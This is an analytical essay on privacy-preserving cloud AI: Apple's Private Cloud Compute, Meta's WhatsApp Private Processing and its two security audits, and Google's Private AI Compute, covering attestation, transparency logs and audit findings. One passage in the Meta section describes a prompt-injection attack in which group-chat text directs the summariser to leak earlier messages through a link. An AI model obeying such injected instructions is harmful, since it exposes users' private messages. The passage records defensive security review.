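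Encrypting each request for a short list of servers limits the damage from a stolen one. If Apple had 10,000 servers and sent each phone a list of 40 (both numbers are invented), a server controlled by an attacker would be on the list for 0.4 per cent of requests. Controlling ten servers would raise that to about 4 per cent, but the attacker still couldn't pick the victims. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer couldn't tell which request came from the intended victim, but could reach them by putting the bad server on every list. That server would then be on the list for 100 per cent of requests, and Apple says statistical audits of how servers are chosen would catch this. Trail of Bits was doubtful, because an attacker with that much control should be able to fake the statistics too, unless the auditor measured traffic on the network itself.

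### What Apple publishes and what researchers can do with it

The log shows a researcher which releases exist and that Apple has not deleted or replaced any. To find out what a release does, the researcher needs its software image. Apple promises to publish an image for every production release, including the operating system, the applications and all other executable files. The researcher hashes the files, compares the result with the log, and then reverse-engineers the programs. Comparing an image with the previous one narrows the work to what has changed, such as a new log field or a new outgoing connection.

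The images include readable copies of iBoot, the firmware that starts the operating system, and sepOS, the firmware that runs on the Secure Enclave. Apple had not published either in this form for any of its platforms before. A flaw in either could undermine everything that depends on it, including the list of permitted code and the protection of the decryption keys.

In October 2024 Apple made the remaining material public, after giving auditors and some researchers early access. The announcement, *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, listed source code for four projects. CloudAttestation creates and checks the servers' attestations. Thimble includes the program on the phone or Mac that rejects servers whose releases are not in the log. The third project, splunkloggingd, filters the logs that leave a server, and publishing its source at least lets outsiders study the filter that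 Trail of Bits had asked about. The fourth, srd_tools, contains the tools for the research environment.

This code has a limited-use licence and is only part of the system. The builds are not reproducible, so a researcher can't compile the source and get the measured program. Apple also strips out the symbols, the names programmers gave to parts of the code, which would make the compiled program easier to follow. A researcher can read the source to see how Apple intended the check to work, but has to study the compiled program to find out how it actually works.

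The most unusual item is the Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools that boots a PCC release in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. The applications are the same as on a production server, but Apple adapted the kernel and boot process to run in a virtual machine and included a virtual Secure Enclave. Researchers can send prompts to the release, follow the data through it with a debugger and see what the software tries to write or send. They can also modify the software to test attacks they could not legally try on Apple's servers. By 2026 the Security Guide had chapters on a research variant of the software and on replacing PCC's applications with stand-ins that the researcher controls.

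The environment comes with demonstration models, so researchers cannot use it to examine the model that answers real requests. Husain and Nguyen also point out that researchers cannot load their own programs onto production servers, so they can only infer from attestation that those servers behave like the copy on a Mac.

Apple's Security Guide states what each part of PCC is supposed to do, and researchers can test those statements against the software. It also analyses the attacks that Apple expects. The contents page that ConductAtlas copied shows that PCC had grown by 2026 to generate images and speech, describe videos from home security cameras and run agents that use tools. One kind of agent keeps a limited amount of information between requests, so researchers checking the promise of stateless computation now have to establish what those limits are. The guide also has a chapter on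 settings and data files that Apple can change while a server is running. Husain and Nguyen warn that inclusion in the log does not establish what every such file or setting means for privacy.

Apple pays for reports of serious flaws. The maximum rewards announced in October 2024 were:

| What the attacker achieves | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Runs any code, with any permissions, on a PCC server through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
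| Obtains a user's request data outside the protected servers through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Obtains such data from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Runs code that the attestation does not cover, from a privileged position on the network | $100,000 |
| Finds data exposed by accident through a mistake in deployment or configuration | $50,000 |

Apple described these sums as comparable to its rewards for flaws in the iPhone's operating system, and said it would consider serious problems outside the listed categories. Apple itself judges each report. The rewards give researchers a good reason to look for mistakes, but they are less suited to someone who suspects that Apple deliberately built a release to collect data.

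### One company signs the releases and makes the chips

The hardest suspicion for PCC to answer is that a signed release might secretly keep copies of requests. Apple alone decides which releases its phones accept, but a government could order it to sign such a release, or a thief could steal the signing key and sign one. The log would record the release but would not stop phones from sending it data, and researchers might find the copying only after Apple published the image.

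Apple's control of the hardware creates a second problem that the log can't reveal. Apple issues the certificates for the keys inside its servers. If it certified a key and kept a copy, it could use the copy on any computer to sign an attestation naming a genuine, published release. The phone would find that release in the log and connect, and researchers studying the published image would find nothing wrong. Mortensen gives other examples of how keys could fail, such as a factory giving every server the same trivial key, and says he is not accusing Apple of any of this.

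In 2026, when Apple was extending PCC to Google's data centres, flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* raised a different objection. It does not object to Apple keeping the signing key, but argues that without a reproducible build, nobody outside the company can confirm that the servers run the published source code. That is correct about the source code, but outsiders can still match the published images to the log and examine the images.

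Apple's main safeguard against bad releases is the risk of exposure, since the log keeps a lasting record of every release that its phones accept. Because the load balancer can't recognise individual users, Apple could not easily send one person's requests to a server with a bad release while everyone else used good ones. It would have to deploy the bad release widely, which researchers would be more likely to notice. This argument is fairly strong against an order to spy on one journalist, but weaker against someone who wants everyone's data for a few weeks and doesn't mind being caught later.

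Apple has not offered to share the decision about which software its devices accept. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its June 2026 post about the move to Google's data centres, Apple presents its "complete control over PCC software" as a protection and says that its devices will accept only software it has approved. This should reassure a user who worries about Google, but not one who worries about Apple.

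For outside assurance about the hardware, Apple commissioned the accounting firm EY to examine how it admits servers to PCC. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers the year to the end of April 2026 and concludes that Apple's controls worked effectively throughout. Each server has to pass five checks before Apple's offline certificate authority issues a certificate. Several people have to take part, and Apple's tool compares the server's measurements with the log.

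EY's opinion is useful evidence against the copied-key fraud and against careless handling of servers. But EY did not examine the integrity of Apple's AI services, so the opinion does not cover whether the releases in the log protect anyone's data. EY also excluded the physical security provided by three companies that house some of the servers. Only Apple's management, members of its programme for security researchers, and its business customers may rely on the opinion. Others may read the report only if they agree not to rely on it.

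The two AI developers in the earlier example could not accept these terms from each other. If one of them ran the go-between in the way Apple runs PCC, it could approve a release that copied its rival's training records, and the rival would learn of this only after handing them over. They would need a stricter rule than the one Apple's phones apply:

accept = signature valid AND measurement in the log AND release reviewed by the client's own side

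Mortensen's sample client code includes this last condition because a published program isn't necessarily trustworthy. Apple has a practical reason to leave it out. A service with a huge number of users sometimes has to install a security fix within hours, and it can't wait for reviewers who may be slow or disagree. Two developers who ask a fixed question a few times a year could wait.

### Who watches the log

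Every phone that uses PCC checks the log, but only for the releases on the servers it is about to use. Users can also export from their devices a record of their requests and of the software that handled them, although that helps only if somebody examines it.

Apple's tools let anyone audit the log. A user of Apple's developer forum did this in 2026 and described the result in the thread *PCC VRE*. The log passed the audit, but the user could not download the files for one of the releases. An Apple engineer explained that the tool lists only the ten latest releases by default, and that Apple had not yet published files for any of them. The user would have to list 50 releases and look for those marked as downloadable. Apple had allowed itself up to 90 days to publish the files, so the delay did not in itself break its promise. But anyone watching the log that day could see the ten latest releases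 listed and could not inspect any of them.

Outside developers also maintain tools for this work. One is ipsw, an independent program for studying Apple's software, and the changelog in NewReleases' *github blacktop/ipsw v3.1.670* lists improvements to its command for downloading PCC releases. This suggests that some researchers download the images regularly, although it isn't evidence of how closely anyone reads them. University researchers have studied the system too, including Dittmar and colleagues, who looked mostly at the software on the user's device. In 2024 Apple committed to keeping the log, publishing the images, providing tools and paying rewards, but not to appointing an outside body to review each release.

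A watcher also has to know that Apple is showing everyone the same log. One solution is a witness, an independent party that checks that a log has only grown and then signs its current state. If phones require a witness's signature, the log's operator can't show one person a different version without the witness's help, as transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a Hacker News discussion of Apple's October 2024 release, the commenter kfreds asked Apple to add witness signatures to its log, which suggests that it had none at the time. Adding witnesses would be a much smaller concession than letting outsiders approve releases, because witnesses would not have to read code or delay urgent fixes, and Apple would still control what the phones accept.

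## WhatsApp's Private Processing in 2025: two audits before launch

Apple makes the chips, signs the software and keeps the log for its AI service, so its users depend on Apple for almost everything. When Meta built a similar service for WhatsApp in 2025, it divided these jobs among several companies. It bought chips from AMD and NVIDIA, and hired one outside company to relay requests and another to keep the log. It also paid two security firms to examine the system before launch.

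WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers can't read the messages they carry. Meta announced Private Processing on 29 April 2025 as a way to run AI on those messages without giving up that protection. Its first two uses were summarising unread messages and suggesting wording for new ones. Both are optional, but anyone who asks for a summary sends other people's messages to the server too. A setting called Advanced Chat Privacy lets people keep a sensitive chat out of AI features.

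### From the phone to the model

A request passes through these steps, as Meta revised them after the audits:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential from Meta, which shows that it belongs to a real WhatsApp user and limits how many requests it can make.
2. It fetches the encryption key for Meta's gateway from Fastly, a company that delivers web traffic for other firms.
3. It sends the request to Fastly's privacy relay, which removes the phone's network address and passes the rest to the gateway.
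4. The gateway removes the outer layer of encryption, checks the credential and picks a machine without knowing who is asking.
5. A confidential virtual machine there, called the orchestrator, sends its attestation. The phone checks it and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the orchestrator.
6. The orchestrator checks the attestations of the virtual machines that run the models, sends them the messages and returns the result.

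AMD's SEV-SNP protects the virtual machines but not the NVIDIA H100 graphics processors that run the models. NVIDIA's chips have their own confidential mode, with a separate attestation and an encrypted channel to the main processor. In NCC Group's report, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) identify the model that wrote the summaries as Llama 3, a small Meta model with public weights. A private Meta model then checked whether each summary met the company's standards.

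Apple's anonymous tokens carry a signature that anyone can check. Meta's credentials rely on a secret number, k, that only Meta holds. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, the report of the Trail of Bits audit, give a simplified version of the method:

blinded token = H(x) + r × G
Meta's answer = k × blinded token
credential = Meta's answer − r × Y = k × H(x)

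The phone chooses a random string x and a random number r. H(x) and G are points on an elliptic curve, where points can be added but nobody can feasibly work back from k × G to k. Meta's public key is Y = k × G, so subtracting r × Y removes everything that r added. Meta sees the blinded token when it issues the credential and sees x only when the phone uses the credential, so it can't match x to the blinded token.

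The phone could not check whether Meta had used the right k. Hess and colleagues pointed out that Meta could deliberately give one person a wrong answer and recognise that person's credential when it later failed. Meta also handed out the public keys itself, so it could have given one person a key that nobody else had. The auditors recommended sending a proof with each answer and list these faults as resolved. Fastly now distributes the keys.

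### Who makes the chips and who keeps the log

AMD and NVIDIA hold the root keys behind the attestations, so Meta can't forge an attestation with a copied key, whereas Apple could in principle. WhatsApp's users have to trust AMD instead. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that AMD keeps the secrets from which every chip derives its signing keys, so a thief or a corrupt insider at AMD could forge attestations.

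Because Cloudflare keeps the log, Meta can't by itself get phones to accept an unlisted program or quietly delete an entry. But Cloudflare signs the hashes that Meta submits without evaluating the software they represent. Meta also writes the WhatsApp app that does the checking, and the app's source code isn't public.

### The Trail of Bits audit

Six Trail of Bits consultants examined the system from 3 to 28 February 2025. They spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had Meta's source code, its internal documents and access to working machines, and they assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers. They read code, started the virtual machines under altered hypervisors, and sent large amounts of automatically generated input to the interfaces between host and guest. They did not try physical attacks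 or review the software of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA. They spent another five engineer-days in April and May checking Meta's fixes.

Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards. They also listed 28 findings:

| Severity | Fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
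| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 | 28 |

Trail of Bits discussed the results in an April 2026 post, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. The firm attributes the problems to how Meta had built and deployed the system, not to the idea of a TEE, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

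### Data outside the measurement

A virtual machine needs some server-specific information, such as network addresses. Meta's host computers supplied it on a small virtual disk that the measurement did not cover. One file on the disk set environment variables, named values that programs read when they start, some of which can make a program load additional code. Anyone who controlled the host could therefore have run their own code inside the protected machine, and the phone would still have received the measurement of the published image.

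Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that Meta couldn't easily fix this by measuring the settings too, because they describe parts of its internal network that may change quickly. Meta instead restricted what the settings can contain. The virtual machine now accepts only a fixed list of variable names and limits each value to 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, underscores, dashes or dots. The machine checks the settings before any service that uses them starts.

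The host also supplies the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it has and how to use it. The measurement did not cover these tables either, though they can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. In a test, Hess and colleagues used their own table to write into the virtual machine's memory. AMD already knew about this weakness. Meta switched to a modified version of a small Google bootloader to start the operating system, and added checks on the tables. Trail of Bits says that tampering with the tables now changes the measurement.

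With either fault, the two AI developers in the earlier example could read every byte of the measured software, agree that it contained nothing malicious, and still lose their records to whoever ran the machine. Their reviewers would need a full list of what the host can pass to the software, and a reason why each item is harmless.

### A self-reported version and a reusable attestation

Two of the checks that Meta now lists for the phone were incomplete in February 2025. The phone rejected old AMD firmware, but it took the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware itself fills in, so compromised firmware could report a newer version number. AMD also writes the version into the certificate for each chip's signing key, and old firmware can't obtain the key for a newer version. The phone now requires the two numbers to match, although that can't stop a forger who has extracted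 a chip's underlying secret.

The attestation was also reusable because the phone contributed no random number to it. A server could present the same report and key to any number of phones. An attacker who stole a key once, perhaps in a laboratory with plenty of time, could have used it to impersonate the service from an ordinary computer. Meta's system made a new key every five minutes, but Bakos Lang and colleagues found that each certificate was valid for a year. Meta first cut the validity period to ten minutes, then included a random number from the phone in every attestation.

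The phone accepted any genuine AMD chip, so the stolen key could come from a machine that wasn't Meta's. Hess and colleagues point out that keys from compromised AMD chips are freely available online, and that AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. They rated this fault as high severity and consider it only partly fixed. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, and plans a stronger method in which the hardware proves that it belongs to Meta. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that a forger would also need to get past the encryption between the phone and Meta's gateway. That would be hard for an outsider but easier for somebody inside Meta. Research on diverted connections in 2026 made it more important to know which machine is answering.

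### Images that outsiders could not rebuild

The other high-severity fault that Meta only partly fixed was that nobody outside the company could rebuild its virtual machine images from source, though Meta had promised to release the images. Each image contained a customised version of Linux, with public packages and programs that Meta had compiled itself. Changing one instruction in one of those programs could be enough to add a back door.

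Meta's internal process for building and deploying the bootloader was also weak. An engineer compiled it by hand, and the deployment system fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues thought a single engineer could have inserted malicious code with very little chance of anyone finding it, including Meta's security staff. This would have undermined the log, which is useful only if someone eventually notices a bad release.

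Meta now builds the images automatically and checks that each program comes from recorded source code. That protects Meta against a dishonest employee, but outsiders still have to trust Meta that the process works as described. The auditors also asked Meta to publish more source code and release open-source tools for running the images on ordinary cloud machines. Meta says it is working to make the builds easier to reproduce.

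### One honest party

Hess and colleagues also found that the log depends entirely on Cloudflare's honesty. Cloudflare numbers and signs each entry separately, and nothing in one entry refers to the entry before it. If Cloudflare and Meta cooperated, they could show one researcher a certain hash for entry 50 and show another researcher a different one. The two would have to compare every entry to discover this. The auditors suggested linking the entries:

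new log digest = H(previous log digest, new entry)

Two people with the same latest digest would then know they had seen the same history. For the long term, the auditors recommended a hash tree like the ones web browsers rely on for certificates.

The auditors rated this finding informational because their assignment excluded collusion between Meta and Cloudflare. Meta replied that two separate companies would have to collude to break the current system, and that future versions would not require trust in any particular company. Meta had not changed the log's structure by October 2026, when it published the third version of its white paper.

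Bakos Lang and colleagues also criticised this arrangement because Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. The two companies' main reason to be honest with users is therefore the damage to their reputation if they were caught helping Meta. The researchers also told Meta to stop using the term "inclusion proof" for a mere signature on a hash, because the term implies a hash tree.

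Two rival developers could easily improve on this by each keeping a copy of the log, or by each appointing a log keeper and accepting only releases that both keepers had signed. WhatsApp users can't negotiate such terms with Meta.

### The faults Meta left

Meta gave reasons for leaving eight findings unfixed, all rated low or informational. It judged that timing attacks to pick out one person's requests by region would be difficult once enough people used the service. It said it was already working on protection against future quantum computers. It also argued that its code reviews and access controls limit the risk that an employee could swap file names within a model package, whose hash does not record those names.

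One of the unfixed findings resembles the problem Signal spent years on. Before a model reads a message, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into short pieces and looks each one up in a table. The host can't read the text, but it may see which parts of the table the program accesses and so work out some of the words. Hess and colleagues did not attempt such an attack, but they recommended a closer study. They suggested tokenizing on the phone or rearranging the table for every message. Meta said it would follow the research. AMD considers many attacks of this kind outside SEV-SNP's protection, so the software has to defend against them.

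Another issue is the length of the model's answers. Encryption hides the words but not how many there are, so a model secretly trained to write long answers about certain subjects could reveal when a user mentioned them. A go-between that can answer only "yes" or "no" avoids this, as long as both answers are the same number of bytes and take the same time.

### NCC Group's review

Meta engaged NCC Group in late January 2025 to examine message summarisation. The work took 115 person-days during the first half of the year, about twice as many as the Trail of Bits audit. The reviewers mainly read source code, did some testing on development systems, and checked the service against seven assurances that Meta had given. They confirmed that only the user can start a summary and that the system keeps no messages afterwards. Of 21 findings, Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and left one open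 while it developed a solution.

Bakos Lang and colleagues rated none of their findings above medium. They gave that rating to three faults that Meta has since fixed: Meta could give individual users their own gateway keys, phones accepted old images indefinitely, and the host could attach extra network interfaces to a virtual machine and use them to take data out.

About seven faults appear in both reports, though the two firms often rated them differently:

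| Fault | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured settings file | High | Low |
| Firmware version not checked against AMD's certificate | High | Low |
| Any AMD chip accepted | High | Low |
| Log entries for other services accepted | High | Low |
| Meta could give a user a different gateway key | Medium | Medium |
| Old images accepted indefinitely | Informational | Medium |
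| Length of answers visible | Low | Informational |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the two firms score findings. Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty separately, while NCC Group combines impact, difficulty and other factors into one score. Both thought that a false firmware version would do great harm but be hard to exploit, yet one report rated it "high" and the other "low". Their disagreement about the settings file was real. NCC Group saw that a host could change network addresses unnoticed, whereas Trail of Bits realised that the same file could be used to run an attacker's code.

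Two skilled teams, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, audited much the same system in the same months, and most of what each found, the other did not report. Only Trail of Bits had a finding about the hardware tables, and only NCC Group had one about the extra network interfaces. Their different assignments explain part of this, but a third team would probably have found more.

NCC Group also considered prompt injection, a risk that Trail of Bits had excluded from its assignment. In this attack, text that a model reads contains instructions that change its behaviour. WhatsApp lets people join a group without seeing its earlier messages. A newcomer could post instructions for the model to put those messages into a web link in somebody else's summary, and anyone who clicked the link would send the messages to the newcomer. Meta now shows summaries as plain text without clickable links.

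The reviewers did not consider prompt injection a serious risk to the service as a whole. The model can't take any action, so the worst remaining result is a wrong summary, and other people in the chat would probably notice the strange message. Neither reason would reassure the two AI developers, because they need to avoid wrong answers and only the go-between would read an instruction hidden in thousands of pages of one side's training records. Attestation would correctly show that the agreed model was running, even while that model followed the hidden instruction.

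### What a commissioned audit can show

Meta gave both firms the full source code and access to the engineers who wrote it, which no outside researcher has. Outsiders with only the published images might have found the flaw in the hardware tables, but not the hand-compiled bootloader in Meta's internal storage. The reports are also more critical of Meta than an advertisement would be. They are good evidence that these faults existed and that Meta repaired most of them.

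Meta also paid for both reviews and agreed on their scope, as is normal. The Trail of Bits review did not cover collusion with Cloudflare or Fastly, physical attacks on the chips, or theft of AMD's root key. Those limits are reasonable for a four-week job, but a rival or a foreign government would worry about exactly these attacks. Two developers could each hire their own firm and let it decide what to review.

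Trail of Bits finished its main work in February 2025 and delivered the final report that August, but the report did not become public until April 2026. Until then, people outside Meta could not read the findings or judge Meta's reasons for leaving eight of them unresolved.

By then, the audited software was old. Meta says it releases a new base image for its virtual machines every week, mostly to pick up Linux security fixes, so an audit of one image is 52 releases out of date after a year. Hess and colleagues recommended further reviews as the system developed and a firm limit on the time between logging an image and publishing it. Meta promises to release its programs to eligible researchers, typically within 90 days when it has to keep a security fix confidential.

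Meta has also moved the main application into a container, a separate compartment inside the virtual machine, so that Meta can update the application and the virtual machine independently and researchers can study only the part that has changed. Trail of Bits reviewed a plan for this in 2025 and warned that an attacker who broke out of the container could falsify the attestation of what was running in it. Meta adopted one of the firm's main recommendations, so the virtual machine now checks the log's signature on a container before loading it.

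When NCC Group reviewed the system, each model fitted on one graphics processor. The reviewers noted that a larger model spread over several processors would send data between them unencrypted, although they thought an attack was unlikely. Meta now says that some uses need several processors and that the links between them are unencrypted on this generation of hardware. To protect the data, it relies partly on the speed of the links and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them.

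### Incognito Chat and later changes

Meta later used Private Processing for more than summaries. Incognito Chat, a mode for private conversations with its AI, followed in May 2026. Meta is also working with Confer, the AI service that Signal's founder built. The AI needs the earlier messages to continue a conversation, but Meta's servers are not supposed to keep them, so the phone sends them again with each new request.

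The white paper of October 2026 also covers web search, which neither audit examined. Search queries have to leave the protected machines, so users now depend on the rules for what the model may put in them.

Some features no longer send all their traffic through Fastly's relay. The relay still hides the user while Meta's system picks a machine, but later traffic may travel directly over Meta's network, which can reveal the user's network address to Meta. To stop anyone from steering a chosen person to a chosen machine, Meta selects connections at random from a pool with a minimum size and strictly limits retries. An insider could still learn which machine was serving a particular address, even without having chosen that machine.

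Meta has also made it easier to withdraw a bad software image. In early 2025, phones would have accepted an old image with known vulnerabilities until Meta changed the app. Meta now publishes a signed list of withdrawn images every three hours, and each signature expires after a day, so a phone should stop accepting a withdrawn image within about 24 hours.

Frequent updates would cause more trouble for the two developers than they do for WhatsApp's users. If the developers kept using the image their auditors had approved, they would soon be running software with known flaws. Updating weekly, as Meta does, would require their auditors to review each change within days, or one side would be sending its records to a program that nobody on its side had examined.

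## Google's Private AI Compute from November 2025: the operator's own chips

Google runs its Gemini models on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips it designs itself, while Meta bought the chips for WhatsApp's AI features from AMD and NVIDIA. No outside company therefore vouches for Google's chips. In November 2025, Google launched Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini for phone features that need a larger model than a phone can hold. According to Google's launch post, *Private AI Compute*, the first uses were Magic Cue suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and recording summaries in more languages.

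The data can be as personal as sound from the user's surroundings, the contents of the screen and end-to-end encrypted messages, according to Google's technical brief for the service, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). Google promises in the brief that nobody but the user can access this data, "including Google".

### From the phone to the TPU

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, the public report of a review by NCC Group, describe the route of a request:

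1. The phone shows a Google server that it is a genuine device, using a certificate that its manufacturer built in. The server checks that the phone has not made too many requests and signs a blinded token, by the same RSA method that Apple uses.
2. The phone presents the unblinded token to a privacy relay at Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's network address from Google.
3. Through the relay, the phone opens an encrypted session with a frontend server, which runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. The phone gets another token in the same way for this session.
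4. The frontend passes the request to a second group of AMD-protected servers, which choose a TPU machine to run the model.
5. The answer returns through a third protected group, which checks that it complies with Google's policies and contains no copyrighted text.

The phone repeats this process for each prompt, so Google should not be able to tell whether two prompts came from the same person. At launch, the servers kept requests only in memory and discarded them when the session ended.

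### Who checks the attestation

Signal's, Apple's and WhatsApp's apps examine the server's attestation themselves. Google's phones relied on Google to do it. The phone's software contains a public key, and the private half sits in Keystore, an internal Google service that decrypts data for the frontend. Keystore does this only if the frontend has a token from Borg Prime, the system that controls which programs run in Google's data centres. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the frontend's attestation. The acceptance rule therefore has two parts:

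phone accepts = server can use the private key
server can use the private key = Borg Prime approved its attestation

The phone can test only the first. Anderson and colleagues explain that if Google as a whole wanted to read people's requests, it could have Borg Prime approve a doctored frontend that copied them. The relay would then be the only protection, because it makes it hard to single out one person.

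The reviewers concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, since no single insider controls Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPUs. They thought Google's own ability to access the data was unavoidable, because whoever designs a chip that handles readable data can build in a hidden way to leak it. Cryptographic methods that would hide the data from the chip can handle only simple tasks so far, and a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks.

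That argument is sound for the chips but not for Borg Prime. A phone could itself check AMD's signature on the frontend's attestation and look up the measurement in a public log. To deceive the phone, Google would then need to log the doctored program or tamper with hardware, which is harder to do and to hide than issuing one false token.

### "Comparable to a typical TEE"

AMD's TEEs protect the ordinary servers. For the machines that run Gemini, Google claims only "privacy and security properties comparable to a typical TEE". It bases this claim on the Titanium Intelligence Enclave, security hardware that it added to its TPUs starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. Administrators cannot log in to these machines, which run only software Google has authorised, and guards protect the data centres.

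These measures keep Google's staff away from the data, as a TEE would, but they give the client no attestation from an outside chip maker. The TPU machines prove their identity with keys that Google provisioned at the factory and tied to Titan, its own security chip. Google then compares their software with reference values it keeps internally.

At launch, a Google client could not check for itself which program was running on the TPU, or even whether a TPU had handled the request. The client trusts the frontend, and the frontend trusts the TPU machine because Borg Prime approved it. Google calls this transitive trust. Apple's phones also leave some machines for a server to check, but researchers can download the software those machines run.

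A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) objected that the maker of any TEE could share access to its keys. Google makes the TPUs, and it is also the company that the promise is supposed to exclude.

### What NCC Group examined

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the review between April and September 2025. They began with 21 days on the overall architecture, then spent 20 on the encrypted sessions and attestation, and 44 on the frontend, the relay, the transparency log, and the rules on what data may leave the system. They spent the remaining 15 on the public report.

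The review excluded AMD's platform and the phone apps. The architecture review covered the TPU machines, but neither of the detailed stages examined the TPU hardware. The consultants checked whether Google correctly used ALTS, its protocol for encrypting traffic between its own servers, but did not review the protocol's code. The review therefore gives much better evidence about the servers between the phone and the TPU than about the phone or the TPU.

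The consultants reported 11 findings and rated none above medium. Google acknowledged them all and said it was working on them, though it gave a specific answer to only some:

| Finding | Risk | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| Timing can link people to their requests | Medium | Traffic from other users hides them; a mitigation is in development |
| No limit on queued messages in a session | Medium | Fix in development |
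| No limit on attestation data | Medium | Fix in development |
| Incomplete record of the session's set-up | Low | Designing a fix |
| Malicious app can use up a phone's quota | Low | Reviewing it internally |
| Fragile checks on Android phones' certificates | Low | No specific answer |
| Errors in the session library's documentation | Low | No specific answer |
| Google and a relay company could collude | Informational | No specific answer |
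| Stolen manufacturer certificates could be abused | Informational | No specific answer |
| Owners might extract keys from their phones | Informational | No specific answer |
| Crash tool shows programs' error output | Informational | Its logging already removes user data |

### The timing leak

The token server has the identity of each phone that asks for a token and the time it asked, and the inference servers have each request's contents and arrival time. Blinding stops Google from matching the tokens, but somebody with both sets of times could still guess which phone sent which request. If only one person were using the service at the time, the match would be certain. Each of the four steps in setting up a connection narrows the possible times further.

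Google answered that many people use the service at once, which adds a "significant amount of noise", and The Hacker News (2025) reported that the company considered the risk low. That is reasonable for most people, but Anderson and colleagues warned that it works less well for someone with unusual habits, such as regularly uploading large documents.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a million phones use the service, and 1,000 of them ask for tokens around the time that a very large document arrives. Any of those 1,000 phones could have sent it. If the same person uploads another large document the next morning, and the other phones connect at random, about one other phone will appear on both lists (1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000). After a third upload, the user's phone is probably the only one on all three lists. Anderson and colleagues considered timing the most prominent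 privacy risk in the system because a lone insider with access to the right records might be able to exploit it and would be unlikely to be caught.

### Faults in the attestation code

Oak Session is the open-source library that sets up the encrypted session and carries the attestations. It put no limit on how much attestation data the other side could send before the session was secure, so an attacker could exhaust a program's memory. Unlimited message queues allowed a similar attack. Either attack could stop the service for some people but would not expose their data.

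The missing set-up record could be more serious. In secure protocols, both sides normally hash every message they exchange while connecting, so that they can detect if an attacker has altered one. Oak Session left some of this out. The reviewers could not determine how easy the gap would be to exploit.

The reviewers also found a weak point that they did not count as a finding. One function checks that each valid attestation belongs to the connection on which it arrived, to guard against an operator forwarding somebody else's report. The function looked for mismatches among the valid attestations and reported success if it found none, even when there were no valid attestations to check. Other code should prevent that situation, but the reviewers recommended making the function fail when it occurs.

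### Hashes that only Google could trace

At launch, Google published the brief, the NCC Group report and a public ledger of hashes. It adds the hash of each server program to the ledger before the program handles any traffic. Pixel owners can see in their phone's network log when a feature has used the service. But Anderson and colleagues wrote that only Google, and auditors it allows into its internal systems, could check whether the components had been compromised.

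Even those auditors had trouble. Google's instructions did not explain which signing keys to trust, so a program signed with an attacker's key would have passed. The checking tool printed back whatever text it received, so a crafted input could make it display a false confirmation. Google says it has fixed this fault. The auditors also could not tell whether the log covered every configuration package that affects security. WhatsApp's auditors had found in the same year how much damage an unmeasured settings file could do.

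Some assurances depended on trusting Google. The consultants wanted to confirm that a crash would not leave a copy of a program's memory for engineers to read. They lacked permission to check this themselves, so Google crashed the programs during a screen share and showed them that no copy appeared. They also briefly reviewed more than 370 internal services that the programs were allowed to contact, but a malicious program could ignore the limits on which services it contacts.

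Google already had a more open design for the simpler job of collecting private usage statistics. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* explains that phones can verify that the service holding the decryption keys runs open-source code listed in a public log. The brief names this kind of system as the way to collect statistics from Private AI Compute. Outsiders could therefore check the code that compiled usage statistics more thoroughly than the code that processed users' requests.

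In the brief, Google promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence, to commission more audits and to pay for reports of flaws. In September 2026 it published an updated brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*. Google also says that devices will be able to verify the software before they send any personal data, a check that Borg Prime did for the phone at launch. How much outsiders gain will depend on whether they can obtain and read the programs listed in the public record.

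### A memory locked with the user's key

Alongside the September documents, Google announced in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) that the service would gain a persistent memory that works across a person's devices. Previously, the service had erased everything when a task ended. Google wants an assistant to be able, for example, to continue on a laptop what someone began on smart glasses, but it doesn't present this as a finished product.

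Each user is to have a separate encrypted database on Google's servers, with the keys held only on the user's devices. When the model needs the stored data, the device opens an encrypted channel to an enclave. The enclave decrypts the data in isolated memory, handles the request, saves anything new and encrypts the data again. Someone who copied Google's disks could not read the data, and Google could not open the database while the user's devices were offline.

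The protection is weaker while the enclave is working on the data. Under the old rule, an attacker who broke into an enclave got the requests passing through it. With a memory, the same break-in could expose months of a user's history in one session. A false attestation would also do more harm, because the user's device would unlock that history for the wrong machine.

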